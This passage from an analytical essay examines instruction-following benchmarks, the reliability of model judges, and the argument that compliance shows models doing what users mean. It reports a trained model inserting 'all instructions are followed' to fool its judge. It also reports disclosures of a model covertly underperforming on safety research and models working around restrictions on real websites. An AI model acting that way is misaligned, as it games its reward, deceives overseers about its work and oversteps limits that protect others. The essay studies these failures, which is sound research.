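| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.356 | 0.865 | 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.181 | 0.840 | 0.251 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.609 means that Gemini 3 Pro ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly, compared with 88% for people. All the judges were much better at confirming compliance than at spotting violations. Responses followed 74.6% of the constraints, so a lenient judge is right most of the time even if it misses most violations. The gap between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B may also explain why Peng and colleagues got worse results when they replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B in training.

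Judges did better when they used a checklist of constraints than when they only compared two responses. They had the most trouble judging style and whether a response suited the situation. They were also less reliable when instructions had more constraints and when stronger models had written the responses. Judges are therefore least reliable on subtle instructions and advanced models, where these benchmarks matter most.

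Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions themselves, since the human graders didn't fully agree with the reference labels either. A noisy judge can still be useful for comparing models. In ComplexIF, replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average, yet the three judges ranked the 14 models almost identically. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 models and GPT-5.5 the strictest for 13. A judge that is lenient to every model can preserve the ranking, but its scores don't reliably show how often each model fails. GPT-5 scored 77.9% on AdvancedIF, but we can't conclude that it fails 22% of such requests, because o3-mini's verdicts on that kind of task had an F1 score of only 0.723 against human labels.

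Another problem is that a model can learn during training to influence its judge. He et al. saw their model add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving a high reward. They trained a better judge and added criteria against such remarks and unfinished responses. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

### The argument from compliance to safety

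A capable system that obeys the letter of an instruction could do serious harm that nobody wanted. It would therefore be good news if the rise in compliance meant that models were getting better at doing what people mean. The argument for this has three premises:

1. More capable models comply with instructions more often.
2. Compliance reflects an understanding of what the user wants.
3. A model that understands what the user wants will act on it.

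From these it follows that more capable models will do what people mean.

The best case for this kind of optimism is "AI is easy to control" (2023) by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, which doesn't depend on benchmarks like IFEval. It argues that developers have far more control over an AI than people have over each other, because developers can inspect and change every parameter of a neural network, and training adjusts the whole network towards the behaviour it rewards. Belrose and Pope also argue that human values are simple enough for children to learn and that they appear throughout the text models train on, so a model should learn them early, well before it could be dangerous.

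In "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013), Rob Bensinger replied to an older version of the argument. Critics had asked why an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would be too stupid to see what its makers meant. Bensinger answered that it might see this perfectly well, but it would act on the goals it has, and knowing what its makers wanted doesn't by itself make that its goal. If they gave it the wrong goal, a more intelligent version would understand their mistake but have no reason to correct it.

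Bensinger was writing before large language models, when it was natural to imagine programmers specifying a goal directly. Belrose and Pope respond well to that picture. A language model learns about human wishes in pretraining, and post-training can then reward it for acting on what it has learned, so developers don't have to define "what the user means" from scratch. But this only works if the reward favours responses that give users what they meant over responses that merely look as if they do. The disagreement is therefore largely about how reliably training gets a model to act on its understanding of what people want, which is partly an empirical question.

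### Does compliance rise with capability?

The trend over time supports this premise, since newer models did better on AdvancedIF as well as on IFEval.

Compliance is only loosely linked to capability, though. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on IFBench despite its strength in coding, and IF-RLVR raised an 8B model's IFEval score above that of a 405B model. Developers can raise compliance separately from capability, so whether it keeps rising depends partly on what they choose to train.

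### Does compliance show understanding?

Satisfying a constraint requires some understanding, since a model must at least recognize what "no commas" means. But it requires much less than understanding what the user wants, since even an answer with no useful content, such as "Agenda agenda", can get full marks.

The strongest evidence for the premise is the correlation of 0.92 in ComplexIF. If a model from a varied group does well on verifiable constraints, it will probably also do well on instructions about tone and audience. The scores are therefore useful for roughly comparing models that weren't trained specifically for the test. But in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, IF-RLVR raised compliance while lowering scores for meaning and usefulness, so the correlation may not hold for models trained on the constraints.

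Low compliance is equally poor evidence that a model misunderstood an instruction. A model may interpret a request for exactly 500 words correctly and still write the wrong number. In ComplexIF, the models satisfied the ordinary criteria more than twice as often as the verifiable constraints, many of which require unusual control over word positions or lengths. Scores on difficult constraints could therefore underestimate how well models handle everyday requests.

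### Does a model that understands act on it?

Constraint training gives a small example of how a model can have an ability without using it. Before IF-RLVR, the model that later answered only "config" explained the same code properly. Tülu 3 8B kept most of its knowledge while its answers got much worse.

This supports Bensinger's point that knowledge alone doesn't determine behaviour. It doesn't show that the model knew its answer was useless and gave it anyway, because nobody asked the model whether the answer was useful. CALIF, the remedy, also gives Belrose and Pope some support, because it prevented most of the damage by changing the reward slightly, without teaching the model anything new about what users want. At least at this scale, developers could correct the behaviour once they noticed it.

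Two disclosures from 2026 concern more serious failures in much more capable models. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", OpenAI (November 2026) reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model did better on matched tasks with a different stated purpose, so a simple lack of ability does not explain the difference. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", Anthropic (October 2026) reported that its models took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

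OpenAI's case is direct evidence against the third premise as a general rule, because the model could do better work but did not. Anthropic's case is less clear, because the model may have misunderstood how far the restriction it worked around applied. Its model's behaviour also resembles the familiar trade-off in which a model breaks a constraint to complete a request, but here the constraint protected other people.

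Neither kind of failure would necessarily lower a constraint score. Deliberately weak research can have the right headings and stay within its word limit. An agent can also produce a correctly formatted report after getting the information in a way it shouldn't have. Model judges that see only the final response have the same blind spot that *The Compliance Gap* describes in verifiers.

The disclosures show that capable models can fail in ways these benchmarks were not designed to detect. They do not show that high constraint scores make such failures more likely. They also give no reliable estimate of how common the failures are, because companies look for failures and report the ones they find, while sessions in which a model does as asked get no attention.

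A more direct test of the third premise would measure understanding and action separately. Researchers could show a model several responses that all satisfy the same constraint and ask which one the user would want. They could then give it the original prompt in a new conversation and see what it writes. If it picks the full explanation as the better answer but writes something like "config", lack of understanding cannot explain the poor response. Repeating the test before and after constraint training would show whether the training changes which response the model picks or only what it writes. For agents, the researchers would also need to record each action and vary whether the model has reason to think anyone is watching.
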